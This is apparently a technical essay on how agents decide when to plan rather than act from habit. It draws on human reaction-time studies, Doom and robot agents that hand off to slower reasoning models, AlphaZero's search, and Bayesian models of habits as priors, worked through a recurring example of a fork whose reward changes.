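If people decide whether to plan in this way, they should take longer when a plan could change their choice and respond faster once practice has made the best choice clear. Keramati and colleagues compared their model with an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, in which people saw one of two images and had to touch the screen or hold back. They learned by trial and error which response won money for each image, and then the rule reversed without warning. In both the experiment and the model, reaction times were long at first, short once the rule had been learned, and long again after the reversal.

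Only the time before the movement began changed with learning, while the movement itself took equally long throughout. Keramati and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people simply hesitate when they are unsure. They also point to Hick's law, the classic finding that people take longer to respond when they have more options, an effect that disappears with enough practice. In the model, each additional option adds planning time until habit takes over and planning stops. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* adapts the same rule to a search through working memory, which should take place only when it is worth more than the average reward.

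These results fit the theory, but they don't show that people calculate the value of thinking. Uncertainty was also high whenever reaction times were long, so an arbiter based only on uncertainty would produce much the same results. A more decisive experiment would hold uncertainty constant and vary how much is at stake or how quickly people are earning rewards. As an example of people thinking selectively, Callaway and colleagues cite the chess match in which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5, although it evaluated 200 million positions per second and he evaluated about three. But Kasparov must have made up for some of that difference in speed by judging positions well at a glance.

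### A fast player that stops to think

Two studies from October 2026 examine the same problem in artificial agents. In one, *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), an agent plays the shooting game Doom. A fast neural network selects a command every half second, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. A gating mechanism can switch control to a slower model that can reason about text and images, and the game continues while that model runs.

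Bailo first tested the combination without time pressure on 600 questions about which command to give. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers. Alone, one fast model answered 56 percent of the questions correctly, and the reasoning model 69 percent. When the fast model handed the reasoning model the 30 percent of questions it was least confident about, accuracy rose to 75 percent, 15 points higher than when the same number were handed over at random. When Bailo used half of the games to choose the fast model and the share of questions to hand over, the gain over random on the other half was 13 points. Shuffling the order of the answer options reduced this gain to 8 points, and the combination no longer beat the reasoning model alone.

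Two of the most accurate fast models gained nothing, because they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Even the best model for this purpose had only a crude measure of confidence. It was low in the kinds of situation the model handled badly, but within each kind it was no better than chance at picking out the wrong answers. An arbiter that relies on confidence therefore needs a habit whose confidence is low where it fails, which a more accurate habit does not necessarily provide.

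Bailo then let the agents play 33 three-minute games on one map. The gate opened when the fast model's confidence stayed low for several decisions in a row, or when the player was stuck, repeated itself or reached nowhere new. No agent found the exit. With the main fast model and all the triggers, an agent that committed to the reasoner's plans covered 83 cells of the map and opened 8 doors per game. A control agent with the same gate, which followed a fixed instruction to explore whenever the gate opened, also covered 83 cells and opened 9.7 doors. It died 2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3 for the agent that used the plans, but each version played only three games, so this difference may be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from interrupting the habit and committing to exploration, and little from the content of the plans.

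The reasoning model often gave bad advice. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, and in 17 of 25 cases where a closed door blocked a plan, it concluded that it needed a key, although these were ordinary doors. By the time its plans took effect, the image they were based on was typically 9 to 29 seconds old. The model of Keramati and colleagues assumes that planning always reveals an action's true value, so an arbiter built on it would overestimate the value of consulting this planner.

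### A schedule for robots

*When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) studies robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A fast module controls the robot at every step, and a slower one occasionally corrects or updates it. Under the rule Zhang derives, the robot calls the slow module once the probability that the fast one is failing reaches the cost of a call divided by the expected gain from correcting the failure. With the numbers from the fork, this threshold is 0.02 divided by 0.25, or 0.08 again.

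Zhang compared this rule with a fixed schedule in a simulation with an ideal slow module. When the fast module's failures came in bursts, calling the slow module at every fourth step gave a success rate of 76.2 percent. Calling it about equally often, but when the estimated risk was high, gave 82.5 percent. The advantage shrank to half a percentage point when failures were spread evenly over time, and it disappeared when the risk estimate was pure noise on about 80 percent of the steps.

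The time a call to the slow module takes varies widely between real systems. In FiS-VLA, a robot policy, refreshing the slow module took 52 milliseconds, about as long as one fast action. In RoboICL, which calls a language model over the internet, a query took 36 to 52 seconds, while the fast module acted every 40 milliseconds. A poorly timed call is therefore a serious waste in RoboICL but only a minor one in FiS-VLA.

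Better timing did not reliably help in a more realistic test, in which a simulated robot arm moved objects. When the arm had moved less than two centimeters over 15 steps, a trigger called a vision-language model to rewrite the robot's instruction. The calls came when the arm was stuck, as intended, but several versions of this scheme had a combined success rate of 43 percent, against 58 percent for the fast module alone. On a second set of tasks, a version that restored the original instruction when a rewrite didn't help succeeded 48 times out of 100, the same as the fast module. The value of planning thus depends both on when the agent plans and on how well it can turn the plan into action.

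### Learning how long to reason

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each step takes time and computing power. Deciding when to stop is a metareasoning problem in which the text so far serves as the belief. If training rewards correct answers and penalizes length, a model can learn a stopping rule without calculating the value of a computation.

Some language agents already select or adapt how deeply they reason at each step. Bailo lists Pangu Embedded and CogRouter as examples. ReDAct passes a decision from a small language model to a large one when the small model's uncertainty crosses a calibrated threshold. It matched the large model on two sets of simulated tasks while passing on about 15 percent of its decisions. Zhang describes OneTwoVLA, a robot policy that learned to switch between reasoning and acting by producing a marker. To train it, people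 had to mark by hand where each phase began and ended.

Callaway and colleagues show that a learned rule can come close to optimal on problems like those it was trained on. Their method scores each computation with a weighted sum of quantities that are easy to calculate, including the one-step gain, which tends to underestimate the computation's value, and the value of perfect information, which overestimates it. Only the weights are learned from experience. In one test, the agent had to predict one of two outcomes and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned rule came within about 5 percent of the optimal policy at every penalty level and did 20 percent better on average than the one-step rule. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the result doesn't show how the rule would do after a change of objective.

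### When the arbiter is itself a habit

A learned arbiter is itself cached behavior. Callaway and colleagues cite evidence that people learn when to think at least partly through model-free learning, the same process that is thought to produce habits. If the agent's objective changes, its estimate of how much planning is worth may be as outdated as its estimate of the left branch's value. A second arbiter could decide when to override the first, but its estimates could become outdated in the same way.

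The problem can be worse for the arbiter than for the habit it controls. Suppose the agent stores a single number for the value of checking at the fork. During stable training, every check reduced the reward by 0.02 and changed nothing else, so the stored value settles at −0.02. After the reward on the left falls, a check is worth 0.23, but the agent doesn't find this out because the negative stored value keeps it from checking. The stored value of the left branch at least falls each time the agent goes left and collects 0.25, but the value of checking stays at −0.02 because the agent never checks.

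The arbiter of Keramati and colleagues recalculates the value of planning each time, but only from the cached values. In their simulation of the reversal experiment, planning resumed several trials late, after enough surprises had widened the cached ranges. They also note that changing only what the planner knows, for example through verbal instructions, doesn't change the arbiter's estimate. The same would happen if a designer entered a new objective in an agent's world model and changed nothing else.

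One reply is to give the arbiter signs of change from outside the cache. Zhang shows that the best rule then keeps a running probability that something has changed and triggers planning when that probability crosses a threshold. If the probability starts at 0.01 and the threshold is 0.08, a sign must be almost nine times as likely after a change as before it to trigger planning. If the probability starts at 0.0001, the sign must be about 870 times as likely. Long training in a stable environment lowers the starting probability, so even this arbiter then needs much stronger evidence to trigger planning. No threshold helps if the signs available to the agent are unrelated to the change.

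Another reply is to force a check at regular intervals, whatever the arbiter's estimate. Zhang gives a formula for the best interval when changes come at a constant rate and the resulting error lasts until the next check:

k* = √( 2c / (wπ) )

Here c is the loss from each check, w is the loss from each wrong choice, and π is the probability of a change before each choice. With c at 0.02, w at 0.25 and π at 0.01, the best interval between checks is four choices. The one-step rule would delay the check until the ninth choice, when the probability of a change first exceeds 0.08.

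| Choices between checks | Cost of checking, per choice | Expected loss from wrong choices, per choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The interval does not have to be exact. Misjudging the rate of change by a factor of two raises the total by only about 6 percent, and a tenfold underestimate raises it by about three quarters. But the formula assumes that the agent doesn't learn from going left. If it collects the new reward there and has a learning rate of 0.5, its cache recovers after two trips. Never checking then loses about 0.005 per choice, less than the best schedule loses.

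A third reply is to give the agent a small minimum probability of planning, so that it sometimes plans at random. These random checks take longer on average to find a change than regular checks of the same frequency, but they can restart planning when a learned arbiter has stopped choosing it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single successful check raises the stored value of checking from −0.02 to 0.005, which is enough for the agent to check again the next time.

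The regress objection is correct that some rule must decide when to plan without a further calculation behind it. A fixed schedule is also such a rule, and it is safer than a learned estimate of when planning is worthwhile because stable training cannot weaken it. A designer who changes the objective can do something even simpler and force the agent to plan at that moment, since the designer knows when the change happens. The agent must then either store the result in its cache or keep planning. Otherwise it will use the old stored values the next time it reaches the fork, and turn left.

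## Cooperation within a decision: learned policies that steer a search

In the cooperation account, cached behavior and planning can both contribute to the same valuation of an action, instead of an arbiter choosing between them. Cached values can estimate what happens beyond the point where planning stops, and cached tendencies can determine which actions the planner examines first. Such an agent may plan before every choice and still pursue an old objective, because its planning uses values and tendencies from training.

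### Planning a few steps, then using the cache

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people combine habit and planning in this way, a strategy they call plan-until-habit. A person looks ahead k steps, adds up the rewards expected on the way, and uses a cached value for everything after that. With k = 1, this is the one-step lookahead, with the highest cached value in the next state as V(s′). Changing k moves the person along a scale from pure habit, at k = 0, to complete planning, when k is large enough to reach the end of the task.

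Such an agent's choice at the fork depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the reward on the left, which comes at the third step, has fallen from 1 to 0.25, and two agents have the same correct world model, which includes the new value. The agent that looks three steps ahead finds the 0.25 and turns right. The agent that looks only two steps ahead stops just before the reward, uses a cached value that is still 1, and turns left.

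### The three-stage task

Keramati and colleagues tested whether people plan like this, using a task long enough that someone could plan only part of it. Each trial began with a choice between two images. Each image led to one of two second-stage states with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. There the person chose between two more images, which led with the same probabilities to two of four final states. Only one final state held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved at random to another.

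The three strategies differ in whether a person repeats the first choice after a rewarded trial. Suppose the first choice led to its usual state, but the second choice led to an unusual final state, which held the reward. The other first choice is the better way to reach that final state, so someone who plans both steps switches. For someone who plans one step, the second-stage state just visited has gained cached value, so they repeat the first choice to get back to it. Someone who acts purely from habit repeats the first choice whenever a reward follows it.

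| First transition, second transition | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses the cache | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Thirty students did the task, half with 2 seconds for each response and half with 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed the pattern of full planning, more strongly in the group with more time. The hurried group also showed the plan-until-habit pattern after both rewarded and unrewarded trials, while the other group showed it clearly only after unrewarded trials. The model that best fit each group's choices combined full planning with plan-until-habit and did not include pure habit in the first choice. The weight on plan-until-habit was higher under time pressure.

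People's choices showed a preference at the first stage, even though no reward comes that early, so they must have had some estimate of what came later. If they had stopped planning after one step without looking up a cached value, they would have had no preference at that stage.

The study provides limited evidence about habits. The reward moved every few trials, and the fitted learning rate for cached values was about 0.55 in the hurried group, so these values mostly reflected very recent experience. A habit built up over hundreds of lever presses may not affect planning in the same way. The best models also still averaged two valuations, one from full planning and one from plan-until-habit. The cooperation account therefore still needs something to set the balance, which here means how far ahead to plan.

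Time pressure affects search depth, and practice may too. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, the modeled agent extends its search only where more information is worth the time. Its search gradually becomes shallower as its cached values become more accurate, whereas the arbiters in earlier models switched from planning to habit. The model implies that an agent with long training searches only a few steps before relying on its cached values, so it misses changes further ahead. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people adopt simpler policies as their surroundings become more random, when comparing values precisely is less likely to help.

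### AlphaZero's search, step by step

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a policy prior and a value estimate. The policy prior is a learned probability for each move, which directs the search before the search has evaluated anything. The value estimate is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

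Before each move, the program runs a series of simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, and at every position along the line it takes the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking move a. P(a) is the move's prior probability, n(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it from this position, N is the sum of n(a) over all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a higher prior, shrinks each time a simulation takes the move, and slowly grows while simulations take other moves.

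When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree, the program adds it and calls the network once for its priors and its value. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead. It then averages this value or result into Q for every move along the line, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves, and adds one to each move's visit count. The next simulation starts from the current position. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

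The search therefore uses cached values in place of the rest of the game at the edge of the tree, as in plan-until-habit, and cached move probabilities to determine which branches it extends. AlphaZero may follow one line for twenty moves and ignore another completely, whereas the planner in the three-stage task considers every option down to a fixed depth.

This selectiveness saves much work. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program at the time, and lost none of their 100 games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured the effect of a policy network more directly in the board game Hex. A search guided by the network won 97 percent of its games against the same search without it, even though calling the network halved the search's speed. Doubling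 the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate only to 56 percent.

### The search trains the prior

AlphaZero starts with a network that knows nothing about the game, so its first priors are useless. It improves them by training the network on the results of its own searches. If p is the network's vector of move probabilities, v its value estimate, π the share of visits that each move received, and z the final result of the game, training reduces:

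loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first part of the formula moves the value estimate toward the actual result, and the second moves the prior toward the visit shares. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's parameters small. A search that uses the improved network then finds still better moves. During training, the program ran 800 simulations per move and chose moves in proportion to their visits. It also added random noise to the priors of the current position so that the search sometimes tried moves the network rated as unlikely.

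Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same kind of loop and called it expert iteration. The search is a slow expert that works out good moves, and the network is a fast apprentice that learns to imitate them and then guides the next search. They compare this with a person whose intuitions improve through study and then make further study more effective. They found that the network should learn the visit shares and not just the chosen move. Networks trained either way predicted the search's choice about equally often, but those trained on visit shares played about 50 points better on the Elo scale used to rate players. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

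### What the selection rule optimizes

AlphaZero's designers built the score by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later proved that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The visit shares approach the policy y that maximizes:

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y), with λ = c √N / (A + N)

The first term is the average action value under the policy y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log [P(a) / y(a)], which measures how far y is from the prior P and is zero when they are the same. A is the number of available actions. The search balances the value of the actions against a penalty for moving away from the prior.

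The proof starts by defining an action's visit share as (1 + n(a)) / (A + N), so that the exploration bonus equals λ times the action's prior divided by its share. An action's score is then the rate at which the objective above rises as that action's share grows, apart from a constant that is the same for all actions. Each simulation therefore goes to the action for which another visit raises the objective fastest, and the shares move toward the optimum. If the optimum stays fixed, each action's share ends up within (A − 1) / (A + N) of its optimal value.

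The penalty weakens as the search goes on, because λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. For example, a fork might have priors of 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right and true values of 0.25 and 0.5, with c = 1. Swapping the two probabilities would raise the average value by 0.225. After 10 simulations the penalty would be 0.70, so the swap would not be worthwhile even if the search's estimates of both values were exact. After 800 simulations the penalty would be 0.09, which is less than the gain.

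Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, interpret the optimum as the policy at which every action has the same score, apart from the 1 in the bonus's denominator. If the scores differed, shifting visits to the action with the higher score would improve the objective. In their example of two slot machines that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the search never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits falls in proportion to 1/√N.

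### The fork with a guided search

The same numbers show how long a search takes to overcome an old habit. Suppose training at the fork has produced a prior of 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right. The reward on the left has since fallen to 0.25, and each simulation returns the current reward of the branch it takes. The constant c is 1, and an unvisited branch has a Q of 0. Both scores are 0 at the first simulation, which goes left.

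After 56 visits to left, left scores 0.3747 and right scores 0.3742. After one more visit to left, the scores are 0.3737 and 0.3775, so simulation 58 goes right for the first time and reaches a reward of 0.5. Simulations 59 to 115 also go right, and the last of them puts right ahead, with 58 visits to 57. An agent that stopped searching before then would turn left, even though it planned with the correct rewards.

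The delay depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.01 for right, the search tries it only after 811 visits to left, more than the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran for each move in training. With a prior of 0, the search never tries it. The delay also depends on the starting value of 0 for unvisited branches, which is pessimistic when all rewards are positive. If the search began with the correct cached value of 0.5 for right, it would try that branch after five visits to left.

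Grill and colleagues point out that visit counts are slow to reflect a discovery. After 58 simulations, right has one visit, or about 2 percent of the total. The exact solution to their optimization problem, computed from the values the search has just found, already gives right a probability of 54 percent. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, an agent that used the exact solution did better than AlphaZero's original method, especially with few simulations.

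Later methods also reach neglected actions sooner. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), AlphaZero is not guaranteed to improve on its prior with few simulations, and a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this. It randomly draws distinct candidate moves, favoring likelier ones, and repeatedly drops the weaker candidates until one is left. With two candidates at the fork, it would compare both branches from the start. *MiniZero* (2023) reports that Gumbel methods perform comparably with only a few simulations, though more simulations still help when the agent needs to look further ahead.

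Frankston and Howard's method divides the simulations between actions according to the prior instead of using a score to choose the action for each simulation. Of 100 visits at the fork, about 5 would go right, and the exact solution would then put 63 percent on right. AlphaZero's search would have gone right on 43 of its 100 visits, so it would still turn left. Because the positions to examine are set in advance, the program can evaluate many of them at once. This made many searches from a single position more than 40 times faster, and networks trained with the method reached the same quality in about a third of the time. But a branch with a prior of 0.05 gets only a twentieth of the simulations however good it turns out to be, so the method may miss an advantage many moves down that branch.

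### Out-of-date values at the edge of the search

So far the search has returned the correct reward for each branch. Suppose instead that the rewards lie beyond the point where the search stops, and that the value network still gives the left branch a value of 1. The search then visits the left branch 438 times before first trying the right one, gets a value of 0.5 there, and goes back to the left.

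| Simulations | Visits to right, correct values | Visits to right, left still valued at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 | 58 | 0 |
| 800 | 694 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9,621 | 9 |

More simulations now make the agent more certain of the wrong choice. The penalty for leaving the prior shrinks as before, but the agent now stays on the left because the values favor that branch, not because of the prior. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes a similar limit for Gumbel AlphaZero, whose guarantee of improvement holds only if the estimated values of the current actions are accurate.

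Extra simulations do help if they reach the changed reward. Suppose ten states lie between the left turn and its reward, with no choices along the way, and the network values each of them at 1. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, so the first ten visits to left return 1 and all later ones return 0.25. The average for left falls below 0.5 after 30 visits. The search visits left 81 times before trying right, instead of 57, and right takes the lead at simulation 163 instead of 115. But if each of the ten states offered two choices, more than 1,000 states would lie before the rewards, and the search could run out of simulations before reaching any reward.

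If a designer changes what counts as a win in AlphaZero, the result of every finished game that the search reaches changes too. The network's estimates for unfinished positions, which are specific to the game it trained on, stay the same. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same learning method mastered three games, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A search near the end of a game would therefore reflect the new objective long before a search in the opening did.

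After the reward on the left falls, every cached value on that side is too high, so averaging over many positions does not solve the problem. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search works well with an imperfect network because errors tend to cancel when it averages values across a large part of the tree, but this requires some values to be too high and others too low.

Taking uncertainty into account may not help either. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) prove that planning within a limited set of states, with the current policy's true values at the edge, does at least as well as improving only the next action. Because real agents have only estimates of these values, the researchers also derive a rule that multiplies each action's estimated advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average) by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where σ² is the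 variance of the estimate's error and τ² measures how widely advantages vary. Uncertain estimates therefore move the agent less from its prior. The rule improved overall results in tests that included chess and Go on a small board, but it assumes that errors average out to zero, and at the fork the error is 0.75 in the same direction every time. Years of steady reward could also make the estimate look so certain that the rule would hardly reduce it.

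### How much the search adds when the agent acts

The influence of a search on behavior also depends on how often it disagrees with the prior. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied this in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned world model, so its predictions of reward can go out of date. The researchers removed the search from different parts of the process in eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, puzzles and Go on a small board. On a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero, a version with only one step of lookahead in training scored 46.7. A version that used the full search throughout training but acted directly from its prior scored 90.3.

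By the end of training, most of the benefit of planning had thus passed into the cache. In another comparison, searching before each action added 7.4 percentage points compared with not searching, and only Go and one of the robot tasks benefited strongly. Searching much longer than in training, with 625 simulations, lowered the typical score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the world model accumulate over imagined sequences of actions. These results are six years old and come from one agent. Silver and colleagues had found that AlphaZero kept getting stronger with more thinking time in chess and shogi, so the benefit of searching varies greatly between tasks.

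A search that adds little while the reward stays constant may still help after the reward changes. A well-trained prior matches the search on most choices because it learned from earlier searches for the same reward. Once the reward changes, the two should differ more often, so the search has more to correct.

Hamrick and colleagues kept the same reward but moved trained agents to new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Search helped when it used a perfect simulator instead of the learned world model, particularly for agents that had trained on few mazes. Their scores still leveled off far below those of agents trained on the new mazes. The simulator was accurate, so the limit came from the cached prior and value estimates.

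Another of their tests suggests why a designer can't simply remove the prior. When they replaced MuZero's search with one that examines all actions equally, level by level, scores collapsed even with the perfect simulator, and the agent did much worse than if it had followed its prior without any search. The likely reason is that the value network had been trained on few of the situations that unlikely actions lead to, so its estimates there were poor, and some were far too high. The prior normally keeps the search away from those situations. After a change of objective, the better action may be one of these unlikely ones, and its cached value may be wrong even if the change did not affect the action's true value.

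### Which part carries the old objective

After the objective changes, an agent of this kind can retain the old one in its prior or in the value estimates it uses where the search stops. A long enough search overcomes the prior if every action has a nonzero prior probability and the value estimates are correct. It overcomes outdated value estimates only if it reaches the changed rewards often enough to outweigh them.

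A designer can tell the two apart by giving all actions the same prior and running the search again. If the values at the fork are correct, right then leads by the fifth simulation. If the network still values left at 1, right gets fewer than 30 of 800 visits. In a larger task, poor estimates for unlikely actions could distort the result, so the test is most informative when the designer knows which action should now be best.

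The faults also develop differently if the agent keeps training on its own searches. With correct values and 800 simulations, going right gets 87 percent of the visits, so training raises its prior from 0.05 toward 0.87. With 50 simulations, going right gets no visits, so training pushes its prior toward zero even though the values are correct. The same happens with 800 simulations if the agent still values going left at 1, because going right gets 2 visits, or 0.25 percent. In the last two cases, training strengthens the old habit even though the agent plans before every choice.

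AlphaZero's value network does not have this problem, because it learns from the results of actual games. At the fork, it would learn the new value of left once the agent had gone left often enough and collected 0.25, just as a model-free cache does. To avoid those losses, a designer has to retrain the values on the new reward before the agent acts, or let the search run to the point where the agent collects the reward. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the old prior as a head start when doing so. At the fork, keeping it delays the right choice to simulation 115, which hardly matters to an agent with 10,000 simulations, but an agent with 100 would stop searching before then.

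## Cooperation through inference: habits as priors and goals as evidence

AlphaZero's search uses a learned prior to choose which moves to examine. Another form of the cooperation account also treats habit as a prior, but it describes the whole choice as inference. Before the agent considers its goal, its habits give each action a prior probability. The agent then treats the goal as evidence by supposing that it will reach it. It works out which actions would make this likely and raises their probability, which gives a posterior probability for each action.

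On this view, habitual and goal-directed control use the same probabilistic system, but only goal-directed control conditions on the goal. Every action can reflect both the prior and the evidence, so a habit can partly persist after the goal changes. How much it persists depends on the strength of the prior and the weight the agent gives to the new evidence.

### Weighing reward against a prior

One exact version of this idea gives the agent credit for valuable actions and charges it for departing from its prior. The agent chooses the policy y that maximizes:

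Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(y, P)

Q(a) is the value of action a, P is the prior, and λ is the price of departing from it. KL is the same measure of difference as in the penalty reading of tree search, with the two policies in the opposite order. The best policy is:

y(a) = P(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Z is the sum of P(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve it, so Q(a) − λ log[y(a)/P(a)] must be the same for every action. Solving for y(a) gives the formula. It has the form of Bayes' rule for updating a probability, with exp(Q(a)/λ) as the strength of the evidence for each action.

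At the fork, suppose that training has left a prior of 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right, and that the agent knows the new rewards of 0.25 and 0.5. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

y(right) / y(left) = (0.05 / 0.95) × exp(0.25/λ)

Right is the likelier choice only if exp(0.25/λ) exceeds 19, which requires λ to be below about 0.085.

| λ | Probability of right, correct values | Probability of right, left still valued at 1 |
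|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 89% | below 0.001% |

In AlphaZero, the penalty for departing from the prior shrinks as the search continues. Here the designer fixes λ, so an agent with λ at 0.1 mostly turns left however long it plans, even though it has the exact values of both rewards. Lowering λ solves this problem, but if the value of left is out of date, it also makes the agent rely more on that wrong value.

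Persistence also increases gradually with the strength of the habit, so it grows slowly if practice strengthens the prior slowly. With λ at 0.1, the probability of choosing right is 58 percent when the prior for left is 0.9 and 11 percent when it is 0.99.

### Amortized inference, priors and cached values

An agent can train a fast mapping to reproduce the formula's answers instead of applying the formula afresh at every choice. This is called amortized inference. Suppose a sign at the fork shows the day's reward for going left, while the reward for going right is always 0.5. The agent starts from an even prior, with λ at 0.1. It could calculate the probability of going right each time it reads the sign, or it could calculate that probability for many possible signs in advance and train the mapping to produce it from the number on the sign.

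The mapping is reliable only for questions like those in its training. A crude mapping trained on signs from 0.8 to 1.2 might give each new sign the answer for the nearest training sign. For a sign of 0.25, it would then give the answer for 0.8, a 5 percent probability of going right, while the formula gives 92 percent. A mapping that had learned the underlying pattern might answer correctly, but its accuracy on the training signs would not show whether it had learned that pattern.

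People often confuse an amortized answer with a prior or a cached value, because the agent can look up all of them quickly. They respond differently to a new sign:

| What the agent stores | Example at the fork | Effect of a sign showing 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized answer | A mapping from the sign to a probability of going right | The answer can change at once, but may be wrong |
| Prior over actions | 0.95 for left | The prior stays the same and competes with the new evidence |
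| Cached value | 1 for left | The value stays the same and hides the new evidence |

AlphaZero's policy network fills two of these roles, since it gives an amortized answer that the next search uses as a prior. The network's input does not include the rules for winning, so its answer will not reflect a change in those rules until it is retrained.

### Intentions in a simulated maze

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) built a complete agent on these lines in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*. The agent forms an intention, a set of four numbers that a neural network turns into movements. It represents each number by a bell-shaped probability distribution. The prior distribution, which produces habits, depends only on what the agent sees and has recently seen. The posterior also depends on the goal, which is usually an image of the place to reach. Both use the same movement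 network, so both can use the movements it has learned.

Training minimizes a quantity called free energy, which has two parts:

free energy = prediction error + KL(posterior, prior)

The first part is small when the posterior intention predicts both the current image and a later one. The second part keeps habitual and goal-directed intentions close together. Reinforcement learning trains the movement network at the same time, and its signals also influence the other networks.

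The agent computes the posterior differently when it learns and when it acts. During learning, it uses amortized inference, in which a network produces the posterior in one pass from the current image and a later image from the same trial, treating the later image as if it had been the goal. When the agent acts, it runs a new search. In each of up to 16 rounds, it tries 256 candidate intentions, keeps the 32 that best predict the goal while staying close to the prior, and generates new candidates from them.

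The agent then combines the two intentions according to their precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation:

z = (w_p z_p + w_q z_q) / (w_p + w_q), with w = 1/σ²

Here z_p is the habitual intention and z_q the goal-directed one. In a simple example, each intention is a single number, where −1 leads left and +1 leads right. If the habitual intention is at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the goal-directed intention is at +1 with a standard deviation of 1, the weights are 4 and 1. The combined intention is then −0.6, which leans left. Swapping the standard deviations gives +0.6. This weighting resembles the mixtures of values in the competition account, but here training also pulls the two sources toward each other.

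A precise habit also saves time. The agent stops searching once the combined intention has an average standard deviation of 0.05 or less. If the habit alone is that precise, the search ends after one round.

### Habit formation and devaluation in the maze

Han and colleagues tested 50 copies of the agent, each with a low-resolution camera, in a T-shaped maze with an exit at each end of the crossbar. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500, the same ratio as at the fork. During training, the habitual intention became precise faster than the goal-directed one. The habit therefore gained weight, and the agent needed fewer rounds of search.

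The left exit then stopped giving rewards, and the experimenters updated the agent's memory to match. The agent always took its goal from the most rewarding place it remembered, so its goal image switched to the right exit immediately. In the first two trials after the change, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of earlier training shifted clearly to the right exit. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted less, and their habits had more weight. Some agents started toward the left exit and changed direction on the way.

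This pattern matches the behavior of the rats that kept pressing after long training. The test differs slightly because the agent was still learning while it acted. But two trials allow at most 24 rounds of training, so relearning probably had little effect.

Longer training also slowed the later recovery, and the habit was only partly responsible. As the agents adapted, the habits of those trained longest became less certain than the others', and these agents relied more on goal-directed control. But their goal-directed control was also slow to adapt, perhaps because the KL term had kept it close to the old habit. Giving the planner full control of such an agent would therefore not remove all of the persistence.

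A related weakness of the stopping rule is that the precision of the combined intention depends on the two standard deviations but not on the distance between the means. An agent with a very precise habit can therefore stop searching even when its goal requires the opposite action. Han and colleagues reply that training makes the distributions wider when their means are far apart. This helps only after the agent has trained on the conflict, so it cannot prevent the first mistakes after a sudden change.

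The habit may not reside in the prior. The earlier agent, in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023), used one fixed distribution as its prior in every situation. Anything it learned about where to go was in the networks that habitual and goal-directed control shared, so resetting the prior would have changed nothing. In the later model the prior does learn, but rewards from the old objective still shape the shared movement network.

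### Habits as a short description of behavior

In the maze agent, habit and goal-directed control differ because only goal-directed control receives the goal. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) instead give both parts of their agent the same information and limit how complex one part can be.

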